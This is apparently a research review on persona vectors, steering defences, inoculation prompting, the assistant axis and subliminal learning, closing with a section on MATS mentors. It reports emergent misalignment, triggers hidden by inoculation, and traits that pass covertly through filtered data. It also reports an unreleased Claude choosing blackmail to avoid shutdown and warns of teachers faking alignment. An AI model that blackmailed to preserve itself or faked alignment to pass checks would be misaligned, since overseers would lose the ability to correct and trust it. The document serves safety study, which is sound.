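*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough independent test of preventative steering against emergent misalignment. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on insecure code and on subtly harmful answers in three other fields. They counted misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the training field. Each result comes from a single run.

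| Training data | General questions, no defence | General questions, evil vector added | Same field, no defence | Same field, evil vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

On general questions, the vector reduced misalignment by an average of 96.6%. In three of the four fields, it also stopped the model from learning much of what the data taught. The data taught bad advice, but the loss still shows that the method doesn't separate the narrow lesson from its broader effects. Grant and colleagues found the same problem with a harmless habit. They rewrote their evil answers in capital letters, and steering that left some of the evil in the model's answers also prevented about half of the capitals. Stronger steering almost completely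 stopped both.

Preventative steering did no harm when Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on useful tasks, such as answering questions in Faroese, but it failed badly in reinforcement learning. Ordinary training raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model from 66% to 91% on mathematics problems. With a weak evil vector, the model stayed at 66%, and with a stronger one it fell to 38%. This is likely because the model writes its own practice answers in reinforcement learning, and it does so while the vector is distorting its activations. Developers now do much of their training with reinforcement learning, so this is probably the most serious practical limit on the method.

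Kaczér and colleagues preferred a simpler defence of their own, which mixes a small number of well-chosen good examples into the training data. With 5% extra data, it reduced emergent misalignment by 94.3% and still let the model learn the narrow task. A simpler version with randomly chosen examples also worked alongside reinforcement learning.

Side effects on safety are harder to predict. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on data that induces hallucination while adding the hallucination vector. As they increased the steering in Qwen 2.5 7B, the success rate of a standard set of harmful requests fell from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score fell only to 77.3 out of 100. The vector changed refusal far more than hallucination. Training on the hallucination data seems to have weakened refusal, so the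 steering may mostly have reversed that effect.

The side effect happened to be beneficial here. With the sycophancy vector, safety tests gave conflicting results. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model complied with 59% of the unsafe prompts in one test, up from 42%, while its score on another test improved slightly. Tang and colleagues ran each setting once and steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered all layers in their follow-up. This may help explain why only one of the teams got hallucination down to its original level.

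### The same idea with a prompt

A developer can also prompt the model to show the trait during training, then remove the prompt afterwards. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that fine-tuning models with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" substantially lowered emergent misalignment on three kinds of data. Unlike steering, this works through an ordinary API.

Inoculation prompts and preventative steering protect the model differently. Grant and colleagues found that the prompts bring the training signal along the trait's vector close to zero, whereas steering reverses it. This would explain why the prompts removed little of a trait a model already had.

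Inoculation can also hide a trait without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that leads it to identify as Hitler, with a system prompt about adopting unexpected characters when role-playing. In nine of ten runs, the finished model didn't identify as Hitler without a system prompt. When the researchers put the training prompt back, it identified as Hitler nearly every time, compared with 31% for a model trained without inoculation. They caution that another prompt gave very different results.

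Nobody has shown that preventative steering leaves a trigger of this kind, but experiments by Grant and colleagues give some reason to check. Some evil remained after either defence, but most of it disappeared when the researchers tested the model with a different system prompt from the one used in training. A developer who tested only with a new prompt would overestimate how well the defence had worked.

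### Finding bad training data

Persona vectors can also flag data before any training takes place. For each training example, Chen and colleagues compare the answer in the data with the answer the model would have given to the same question:

projection difference = *v* · [*a*(question, training answer) − *a*(question, model's own answer)]

Here *a* is the average activation over an answer, and *v* has length one. If a training answer has a projection of 4 onto the sycophancy direction and the model's own answer has a projection of 3.5, the difference is only 0.5, because the model is already almost as sycophantic as the training answer. If the training answer's projection is 2 and the model's is −1, the difference is 3. The second training answer should change the model more, even though it is less sycophantic than the first.

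This measure predicted how strongly a model would show a trait after training on the team's own datasets. The team then scored examples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and fine-tuned models on the highest-scoring examples, on the lowest-scoring ones, and on a random selection. High-scoring examples produced more of the trait than random ones, and low-scoring examples usually produced less.

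The effect remained after a language model filtered out every example that openly showed the trait. This is the strongest evidence that the vectors add something to existing tools, since developers would usually check the data by having a language model read it. Some flagged examples didn't look like problems to people either. Requests for romantic or sexual role-play scored high for sycophancy, and answers to vague questions made models hallucinate more.

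*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically why this works. Influence functions, the standard method, estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Kowal's team instead estimated how much an example would increase activation along a chosen vector. The exact calculation involves large matrices that describe how the weights interact. Replacing those matrices with the identity matrix reduces the calculation to the dot product of the vector with the training signal at one layer. The projection difference uses the gap between the two answers as a substitute for that signal.

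This makes it a rough but fast approximation. In tests by Kowal and colleagues, it took 142 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 for influence functions. They also tested the methods on four datasets in which half the examples were bad. They removed the examples that each method ranked as most harmful, then trained again. Their own, slower method did best on all four, while the fast methods often did about as well as influence functions.

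*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) applies a related method to preference data, which pairs an answer the model should favour with one it should avoid. The method subtracts one answer's activations from the other's and compares the difference with the direction in which the model's behaviour changed.

### Limits of the vectors

The user has to name a trait before looking for it, so a developer who monitors evil, sycophancy and hallucination will learn nothing directly about a problem that no one anticipated.

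The procedure also doesn't work for some traits, because it needs examples of the model showing the trait, and a well-trained model may never produce any. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that a vector from a related, fine-tuned version of the model can work instead. It also reports that two traits can interfere when a user steers both at once, though only if each is easy to steer by itself. Researchers don't yet know whether the pattern of traits carries over from one model to another.

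Persona vectors for different traits are not always independent. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) compared vectors for the five traits psychologists commonly use to describe personality. In all four models tested, the vector for neuroticism pointed partly away from those for conscientiousness and extraversion. The overlap between traits was greater in two Qwen 3.5 models than in Llama 3.1 or Gemma 3. Steering against one trait may therefore shift others, by an amount that depends on the model.

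Both the choice of examples and the final scores depend on a language model's judgement. This is a limited problem, at least for large effects. *PERSONA* (2026) used models from three organisations to score the same kinds of steered answers and found strong agreement. Judge models can still share assumptions about how a trait should look, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) warns against reading much into small differences. It also describes the vectors as a useful summary of what happens inside a model, but not a full account of the mechanism.

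The original study was clearly limited by the size of the models it tested. Later work has partly addressed this for monitoring and steering, but the detailed evidence on preventative steering still comes mainly from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model.

### The assistant axis

Chen and colleagues had asked how many dimensions are needed to describe every persona a model can adopt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) gave a partial answer. Christina Lu did this research under both MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, again with Lindsey. The team had three larger open models (27 to 70 billion parameters) play 275 characters, from consultant and tutor to ghost and trickster. They computed a vector for each character much as one computes a persona vector. Depending on the model, between 4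 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation between characters.

The main dimension was nearly the same in all three models. Characters similar to a helpful assistant were at one end, and fantastical or theatrical ones were at the other. Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation when it answers as itself, minus its average activation over all the characters. Researchers can use the axis without naming a bad trait in advance, because it measures departure from normal behaviour.

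They used it to look for the gradual change that the original monitoring test had left out. Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed near the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions about the nature of AI. In one case, Qwen told a user with growing delusions, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

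Drift doesn't always lead to harm, since a model can take on the persona of an angel as well as a demon. In Qwen, the position on the axis after one turn correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with the rate of harmful answers on the next turn. Models at the assistant end very rarely gave harmful answers.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum size *τ* along the axis, a method they call activation capping. If *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, the new activation is

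*h*′ = *h* − *v* · min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

With *τ* = 2, an activation of size 0.5 along the axis rises to 2, while one of size 3 stays at 3. Capping leaves the model's activations unchanged most of the time, so it is a form of the conditional steering that Turner and Kurzeja had hoped for. On prompts that tell a model to play a harmful character, it reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The team chose the layers and the threshold based on results on these tests, so the figure is probably somewhat optimistic. All the users were simulated, and none of the models was a leading commercial model or used reasoning.

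### Use on commercial models

In its post on persona vectors, Anthropic says only that they give "some handle" on where models' personalities come from and how to control them. It does not commit to using them to improve future versions of Claude, though VentureBeat reported in 2025 that Anthropic had suggested it would. Anthropic also offers a public demonstration of the assistant axis with Neuronpedia, a site for exploring the insides of models, where visitors can chat with a standard model and a capped one.

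The closest documented work on a commercial model concerns emotions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, Anthropic's researchers found similar vectors for states such as desperation and calm in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one test, an early, unreleased version of the model learned that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It chose blackmail in 22% of cases. Strengthening the "desperate" vector raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" vector lowered it. Anthropic has proposed monitoring such vectors as an early warning of dangerous behaviour, but there seems to be no public account of a company doing this, or using persona vectors, on a model that customers use.

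## What is subliminal learning, and is it a robust effect?

Persona vectors flagged some training data that didn't look harmful to a reader. Alex Cloud and Minh Le, Anthropic fellows in the same year, found a stranger case in which a model acquires a trait from lists of numbers generated by another model. They called this subliminal learning.

Subliminal learning can happen in distillation, which means training a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" model. Developers use distillation to make cheaper models or to pass on a skill, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to remove anything unwanted. Subliminal learning could let unwanted traits reach the student despite the filter.

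### The owl experiment

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, used the following procedure:

1. Start with a base model and turn it into a teacher, for example with a system prompt that tells it to love owls.
2. Ask the teacher to continue lists of numbers, such as "285, 574, 384".
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in a strict format.
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the remaining lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
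5. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

The peer-reviewed version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. That student also trained on numbers, so training on numbers alone can't explain the difference.

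Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The emergent misalignment team's "evil" numbers had included 666. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with such negative associations, but their students still gave harmful answers.

The effect also appeared with more realistic data, when teachers wrote computer code or reasoned through mathematics problems. In the reasoning test, one teacher was misaligned from training on insecure code. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and looked aligned. The student trained on the misaligned teacher's reasoning still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This is the most worrying version of the experiment, since developers train models on correct reasoning from other models.

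### Did the filter miss something?

The data might have contained hints that the filter missed, so Cloud and colleagues asked language models to classify the data, put examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait, and read many examples themselves. None of these checks reliably revealed the trait.

Better evidence comes from changing the student model. If the numbers contained hints with an ordinary meaning, those hints should work on any capable model. But numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher affected a GPT-4.1 nano student and not a Qwen 2.5 student. Transfer also failed between most pairs of different GPT models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, and the researchers think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint, an earlier saved version of the weights. These results suggest that the numbers carry a pattern specific to the model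 that generated them.

It's less clear that a student acquires a preference, because the original teachers all liked their animals. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) added teachers that hated them. When asked which animal they loved, students of cat-hating teachers named a cat 39% of the time, almost as often as students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). But students of crimson-hating teachers named crimson as their favourite colour only 3% of the time, compared with 65% for students of crimson-loving teachers. So a student sometimes learns the teacher's attitude, as with crimson, and sometimes only that the subject is important, as with cats.

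### A theorem about shared starting weights

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain why the base model matters. Suppose a teacher and a student start from the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change slightly. If the student takes one small enough training step towards the teacher's outputs on any inputs, the student's weights can't move away from the teacher's.

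The idea of the proof is short. Let *θ*₀ be the shared starting weights and *d* the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so the teacher's weights are *θ*₀ + *d*. For a given input, let *J* be the matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, with a learning rate (step size) of *η*, its weights change by

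*s* = *η* *J*ᵀ*Jd*

The dot product of this step with the teacher's change is

*d* · *s* = *η* ‖*Jd*‖²

The right-hand side is a positive number times a squared length, so it can't be negative. The same argument works for the loss normally used to train language models, because it only adds a non-negative weighting.

For example, a model might have two weights and one output, with *J* = (1, 2) and *d* = (3, −1). The teacher's and student's outputs then differ by 3 − 2 = 1. With *η* = 0.1, the student's step is (0.1, 0.2). This moves the second weight in the wrong direction, but the student still gets slightly closer to the teacher because the dot product of the step and *d* is 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1. If *d* were (2, −1), the outputs would be the same and the student wouldn't move. The student therefore can't move away from the teacher, but it doesn't always move closer.

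Suppose *d* was a training step that gave the teacher a trait, such as being better at some task. A student that moves partly along *d* then gets slightly better at that task too, without seeing any examples of it. The argument holds only if the teacher and student start from the same weights, because otherwise most of the difference between their outputs has nothing to do with the trait.

The owl experiment differs greatly from the setting of this theorem. The owl teacher gets its trait from a system prompt, so its weights are the same as the student's and *d* is zero. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their trait through fine-tuning. Even then, the student usually learns from the numbers the teacher wrote, not from its full set of output probabilities, and the theorem doesn't imply that the effect will be large enough to notice.

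Real training also takes thousands of steps. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the theorem as a statement about the area around the starting weights. Increasing the change in the teacher makes the signal clearer at first, but it can also reduce the share of that change that the student recovers over many steps.

### Learning digits from noise

Cloud and colleagues showed the same effect in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated this experiment in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* to study the gap between a single training step and full training.

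The network has 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher trains on pictures of digits, using only the ten digit outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. Although it never trains on digit images or digit outputs, the student recognised an average of 55% of digits over 100 runs, with a range of 26% to 76%. Guessing would give 10%.

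At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction of the student's update with the direction that would improve digit recognition. The two were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but they pointed slightly the same way on 78% of steps. When the researchers removed this small overlap, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before. At least in this network, the mechanism in the theorem continues through full training and causes the effect. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) suggests the overlap is weak because a few extra outputs reveal only a small part of the teacher's change.

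According to *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), the *Nature* paper also reports negative results for models that started from different random weights. Together with the theorem, those results suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary. But while the 2025 summary claims that the effect occurs "only" with a shared base model, Nature Asia's later wording is "mainly".

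### What carries the trait?

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed that subliminal learning happens because some tokens are entangled, meaning that making one more likely also makes another more likely. A language model calculates the probabilities of all its tokens from a vector with far fewer entries than there are tokens, so it can't adjust each probability independently. In their example, "owl" is entangled with "087". A teacher that loves owls would write "087" more often, and a student that learned to do the same would become more likely to say "owl". Zur and colleagues also found that putting "087" in a prompt could make a model favour owls. But Simon Schrodi and colleagues later saw subliminal learning even when they trained only on tokens that weren't entangled, so entanglement can't be the whole explanation.

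Schrodi's team instead attributed the effect to divergence tokens, the few tokens where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. An owl-loving teacher might continue a list with 4 where a cat-loving one would write 7. Ignoring these tokens in training removes most of the effect, and training on them alone preserves it. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) also found that the signal is concentrated in a few tokens. In number lists from an owl-loving Qwen teacher, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total change the owl prompt made to token probabilities.

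This shows where the signal is, but not how training on a few unusual numbers gives a student a love of owls. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, a MATS-supported project with Neel Nanda among the senior authors. They argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, adding roughly the same vector to the teacher's activations whatever the topic. That vector also changes which numbers the teacher writes. A student with the same weights can most easily imitate those numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the love of cats.

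To test this, the researchers computed a vector for each model. The teacher's was the difference between its mean activations under the trait prompt and under a neutral one, and the student's was the average change in its activations after fine-tuning. The two vectors became closely aligned during training. Removing the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the numbers prevented nearly all of the effect, and undoing the student's change along its own vector removed more than half of the trait.

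The theory also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, Qwen's students generally picked up a preference for the ones that a steering vector could make Qwen favour. For four animals, steering had no effect, and subliminal learning failed as well. The theory could also explain why traits don't transfer between different models, since the same vector would mean something else in another model. Consistent with this, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding random noise to the weights that the teacher and student shared made the effect stronger, which suggests that it relies on accidental connections in the weights.

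Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything, and their results were less clear when they trained Qwen for longer. Tang and colleagues found that steering also predicted transfer in their small models, but the relationship disappeared once they controlled for how strongly the teacher held the preference.

### Can more than a preference transfer?

If students learn only a steering vector, they should acquire only what a steering vector can produce. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) tested this with more complex traits. The team included Owain Evans and two others from the original group.

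| Trait | Teacher's data | Comparison | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the outputs of a random neural network (share of variation explained) | Word lists and answers to ordinary instructions | 0.27 (best linear formula) | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Counting letters (correct answers) | Answers to ordinary instructions | 27.3% (original model) | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Answering in French if the prompt has a female name | Number lists | 0.0% (prompts with male names) | 23.5% | 95.5% |
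| Trying to cheat at chess by hacking the game | Number lists | 10.9% (original model) | 58.3% | nearly 100% |

The random network is the strictest test of whether a new skill can transfer. No model could have seen the network's outputs before, and the teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn them. The student did better than any linear formula could, so it had learned some of the network's nonlinear behaviour.

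Dubiński and colleagues then trained a steering vector directly on this task. The vector matched the student on whole-number inputs like those in the teacher's training data. When they added 0.5 to every input, the vector's score fell to 0.11, while the student's fell only to 0.29. The vector also did worse than the student at counting letters. So a single vector at one layer doesn't seem to explain these cases, though it could still explain the simpler preferences.

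The results in the table come from set-ups that favour transfer. In every task except letter counting, the students trained on the teacher's probabilities for its 32 most likely tokens at each position, which contain much more information than the text. When a student trained only on the text, it learned the right answer format for the random-network task but nothing about the network. The French rule transferred through text alone, but this took 4.5 million number lists instead of 90,000.

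### Is it an artifact of LoRA?

The strongest challenge came in 2026 from Nief, Fu and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap form of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning can change every number in every weight matrix. LoRA leaves the original matrix *W*₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds:

*W* = *W*₀ + (*α*/*r*)*BA*

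If *W*₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, it contains 16 million numbers. *B* has 4,000 rows and *r* columns, and *A* has *r* rows and 4,000 columns, where *r* is the rank. With *r* = 8, *B* and *A* together contain only 64,000 numbers. *α* controls the size of the change. A low rank also restricts the form of the change. At rank 1, every row of *BA* is a multiple of the same row, so the update can depend on only one direction in its input.

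In Nief and colleagues' experiments on Qwen 2.5, subliminal learning was weak at very low LoRA ranks, rose to a peak at higher ranks, then fell again. The peak was at rank 8 for cats and rank 64 for eagles, owls and wolves. Dolphins showed no effect at any rank. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning. The researchers concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA settings.

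The effect also depended on the system prompt. One set of student models trained on numbers generated by a wolf-loving teacher model, with the system prompt "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI. You are a helpful assistant." At LoRA rank 8, these students named wolves in 97.9% of answers when tested with the same prompt, 0.9% with Qwen's default prompt, and 13% with no system prompt. In students trained with Qwen's default prompt, applying the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for cats and eagles. Training had apparently tied the trait to words that appeared in every training example.

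The effect can still be harmful, because developers often use a model with the same system prompt as in training. Nief and colleagues also found that some traits transferred with an empty system prompt, apparently because the traits had become linked to the fixed markers that separate turns in a chat.

### What happens with more data?

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reproduced the inverted U and traced it to the learning rate. Nief and colleagues had used the same rate at every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng's team tuned the rate separately for each rank, rank 1 had one of the strongest effects, and the effect weakened steadily as the rank increased.

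Full fine-tuning still failed to transfer the trait with a moderate amount of data. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, fully fine-tuned students named cats 3% of the time, while rank-1 students did so 87% of the time. But with 500,000 lists, the trait transferred strongly at every rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Extra passes over the same lists helped less than new lists did. High-rank students showed less of the trait after 40 passes over 10,000 lists than after two passes over 25,800.

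Feng and colleagues think this happens because a model with many adjustable weights can memorise a small set of lists one by one. As the number of lists grows, it becomes simpler to learn what they have in common, which is the teacher's bias. Limiting the rank or penalising large weight changes also favours simple solutions. When the researchers added such a penalty, rank-256 students, which had barely shown the trait without it, acquired it about as strongly as rank-8 students.

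The studies also had conflicting results on whether subliminal learning depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns training signals into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all weights, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust it for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that subliminal learning needed an adaptive optimizer, because otherwise a few weights with very large signals dominated the training, but others got it to work with SGD.

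| Study | Model | Number lists | Full fine-tuning | Plain SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nief and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 10,000 | No transfer | Transfer |
| Blank and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 3, 7 to 8 billion | 10,000 | No transfer | No transfer |
| Feng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 10,000 to 500,000 | Transfer at 500,000, not at 25,800 | Transfer at 100,000 (rank 8) |
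| Tang and colleagues | Pythia, 160 million | 10,000 | Transfer, using SGD | Transfer |

The positive results show that LoRA isn't necessary for subliminal learning. They don't show that full fine-tuning is equally risky, since it needed far more data in the 7-billion-parameter model. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the most transfer in each case, excluding students whose writing had become incoherent. That is a reasonable way to test whether transfer is possible, but a developer would choose the rate for other reasons and might see less transfer. The tests used the same system prompt as in training, so the results don't contradict Nief's finding about prompts.

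In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), AI agents doing research on their own found that high-rank LoRA transferred traits better when it changed only the early layers. How this interacts with the learning rate and the amount of data is still unknown.

The GPT-4.1 results can't show how much LoRA matters, because Cloud's team fine-tuned those models through OpenAI's API and OpenAI doesn't disclose whether it uses LoRA. The team's strongest and most consistent results came from these models. With Qwen 2.5 and rank-8 LoRA, the team found the effect for only four animals: cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes.

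### Do the models need the same starting weights?

Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically than earlier studies, mainly with Pythia, a family of small open models whose training is public. They varied the starting weights, the training data and its order, the model size and the architecture. To detect weak effects, they counted how often a student of a biased teacher favoured the animal more than every control student did.

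When the teacher and student were versions of the same Pythia model, the trait passed to the student in 97% of runs, and the typical increase in those runs was 35 percentage points. When the models had different starting weights and a different data order, it passed in 19% of runs, with a typical increase of only 0.8 points. That rate was still far above chance, and the largest increase was 61 points. Traits also passed in both directions between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures.

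Transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but having one makes a very large difference. This is consistent with the theorem, which describes one situation where transfer should occur and doesn't rule out others. The strongest effects between different Pythia models often appeared after long training that also made the students worse at predicting text, so these effects may not reflect normal practice. In a test with larger models, Dubiński and colleagues again found no effect. A Nemotron student trained on a Qwen teacher's answers counted letters correctly 9.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% for its control.

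Small models can influence each other perhaps partly because some of their signal is simple. Tang and colleagues replaced every number in the lists with a random one, keeping only how often the teacher used each number at the start of its answers. These lists still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. Cloud's team had found that shuffling the numbers across answers greatly weakened the effect in GPT-4.1 nano. Larger chat models therefore seem to rely more on the numbers' order and context, which another model is less likely to share.

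### Training on model-written data

Several independent groups have reproduced the basic effect in open models, so there is little doubt that it's real. How often it occurs is much less certain. For example, Nief and colleagues found no effect in Llama 3.1, but Blank and colleagues found one. Studies that ask only direct questions can also miss most of the effect. Feng and colleagues found that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for their favourite animal but still brought up the teacher's animal in everyday answers.

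The main lesson for developers is that inspecting a dataset isn't enough to show that it is safe to train on. The same data can have almost no effect under one training set-up and a strong effect under another. Fine-tuning with LoRA, penalties that keep a model close to its original weights, and larger datasets can each make subliminal learning stronger, though they might all look like sensible precautions.

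More sophisticated filters haven't solved the problem. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested methods that estimate how much each example or token contributes to a student's behaviour. For some animals, removing as little as 10% of the examples undid much of the effect, but the methods didn't work consistently. Removing divergence tokens worked best in most cases. But to find them, a developer needs to compare teachers with different traits, so they have to know what kind of trait to look for.

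Changing the training process has had mixed results as well. One method, liminal training, keeps the student close to the original model early on and then gradually relaxes the restriction. Its developers reported that it suppressed subliminal learning in small language models. In Kitkana and Arora's digit network, it mostly delayed the effect, and average accuracy was still 49%, compared with 55% without liminal training.

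The most practical precaution is to use a teacher with a different base model from the student's, but this doesn't remove the risk. Richer text may still carry traits between model families. Andrew Draganov and colleagues found this with answers to ordinary instructions, even after removing references to the trait. Later work attributed the result to very faint hints in the wording, which a different model could also pick up. That would be a filtering failure rather than subliminal learning in the strict sense, but a developer would face the same problem.

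Developers can also test the teacher before they use its outputs, and test the student with the system prompt it had in training. Cloud and colleagues warn that a teacher that only pretends to be aligned could pass its tests and still transmit the trait. They recommend safety checks that go beyond a model's behaviour, and the *Nature* version suggests monitoring what happens inside the model.

None of these studies shows that subliminal learning has caused harm in a commercial model. Companies' datasets are larger and more varied than the ones in these experiments. Dubiński and colleagues think this could strengthen the effect, but they didn't test it.

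## Did the mentors' research taste make the difference?

The main MATS program lasts about three months, and a badly chosen project can use up most of that time. One common explanation for the five cases is that experienced mentors chose better projects than the fellows would have chosen alone. Researchers call the ability to choose good projects research taste.

### What research taste means

In the narrow sense, research taste is the ability to judge in advance which problems and approaches will produce good results. Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team that studies the inner workings of models, defines it more broadly. For him, taste guides every research decision that has no obvious right answer, including which problem to choose, which odd results to follow up, which experiment would distinguish between two explanations, and what to tell readers.

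Nanda thinks people mostly learn taste, and learn it slowly because feedback is slow. A researcher can find out within hours or days whether an experiment worked, but may need months or years to learn whether the question was worth asking. Someone who has finished five projects has had only five lessons in choosing one. A mentor can speed this up. Nanda advises fellows to predict what their mentor will say before asking, then work out why any answer differed from their prediction. This lets them learn from a bad idea without spending months on it.

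Research taste would also explain how a mentor could make a large difference in about an hour a week. Nanda argues that taste is slow to acquire but very quick to use. He meets each pair of fellows for an hour and a half a week, and describes his main role as lending them his taste while they develop their own. He considers pushing them to abandon a failing direction one of the most valuable things he does for them.

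### What the mentors contributed

Mentors clearly shaped the questions in several cases. Turner supplied the concept of activation addition, and Panickssery proposed looking for a linear refusal direction. Evans supervised the work on out-of-context reasoning and later had the initial idea for *Connecting the Dots*. Anthropic's mentors pitch the project ideas, so persona vectors and subliminal learning probably began with questions a mentor already thought worthwhile, though it isn't clear who first suggested either one.

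Evans's record is the best evidence that mentors' taste mattered. He was a senior author on the reversal curse and subliminal learning papers, co-authored the persona vectors paper, and worked on emergent misalignment. Most of this research is about what models pick up from training data beyond its obvious content. One famous paper could easily be luck, but a series of them on related questions is less likely to be. However, a mentor with one success attracts stronger applicants and more collaborators, so his later successes are weaker evidence of taste than the first.

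### Results that nobody planned

The refusal direction is the clearest counterexample. The team had set out to find a circuit, and the famous result came from Arditi's fallback idea. Nanda, his main supervisor, didn't expect it to matter much, because he considered it standard wisdom that most concepts in a model correspond to a single direction. He later wrote that he had been wrong. His expertise may have misled him, since the idea was new to many readers, who found this demonstration of it very convincing.

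The reversal curse was a by-product too. Balesni and Cooper Stickland noticed it while working on the chatbot experiments, and the resulting paper has nearly four times as many citations as the chatbot paper.

In both cases, nobody chose the successful result in advance, which counts against taste in the narrow sense. Taste in the broad sense could still have helped, since someone had to recognise that the unexpected result was worth pursuing. But Arditi came up with the fallback himself, and two junior members of Evans's team spotted the reversal curse, so at least some of the taste belonged to the people being mentored. The broad definition also makes the explanation hard to disprove, because any successful project involves some good decisions, and it's easy to credit them to the mentor afterwards.

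Mentors can also misjudge whole research directions. Nanda supervised several papers on sparse autoencoders. By September 2025 he had concluded that the technique was useful but hadn't transformed the field as he had hoped. He described small improvements to it as the tail end of a fad, and included some of his own papers in that criticism. Yet among the papers from the five cases for which MATS gives a citation count, Hoagy Cunningham's sparse autoencoder paper has the most citations.

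### The same people recur

The mentors are harder to judge because some of the teams behind the five cases were connected. The table shows the main links.

| Person | Earlier role | Role in another case |
|---|---|---|
| Nina Panickssery | Activation steering: fellow under Evan Hubinger | Refusal direction: mentor in SPAR and co-author |
| Meg Tong | Reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning: fellow under Owain Evans | Activation steering: co-author of the second paper |
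| Andy Arditi | Refusal direction: fellow under Panickssery, then Neel Nanda | Persona vectors: fellow under Jack Lindsey |
| Owain Evans | Reversal curse and out-of-context reasoning: mentor | Persona vectors: co-author; subliminal learning: senior author |
| Alex Cloud | Fellow under Alex Turner, whose stream had developed activation addition | Subliminal learning: joint lead author |

There are smaller links as well. Arditi's team thanked Henry Sleight and other MATS staff for supporting the refusal project, and Sleight later co-authored the persona vectors paper. Cloud was also a mentor between his two fellowships. He and Turner say he began co-mentoring Turner's stream one round after joining it as a fellow. They date that fellowship to summer 2024, one season later than MATS does.

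These links connect all five cases, so the cases aren't independent observations. For example, the success of persona vectors can't be credited only to Lindsey's taste, because it is partly a consequence of the earlier successes. Arditi had already used a difference in means to find the refusal direction, and Panickssery had used one for steering before she mentored him. The project therefore started with a tested method and a fellow who knew it well.

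A standard formula from statistics shows how much this can matter. If *n* observations all have the same correlation *ρ* with one another, they contain about as much information about their average as this number of independent observations:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

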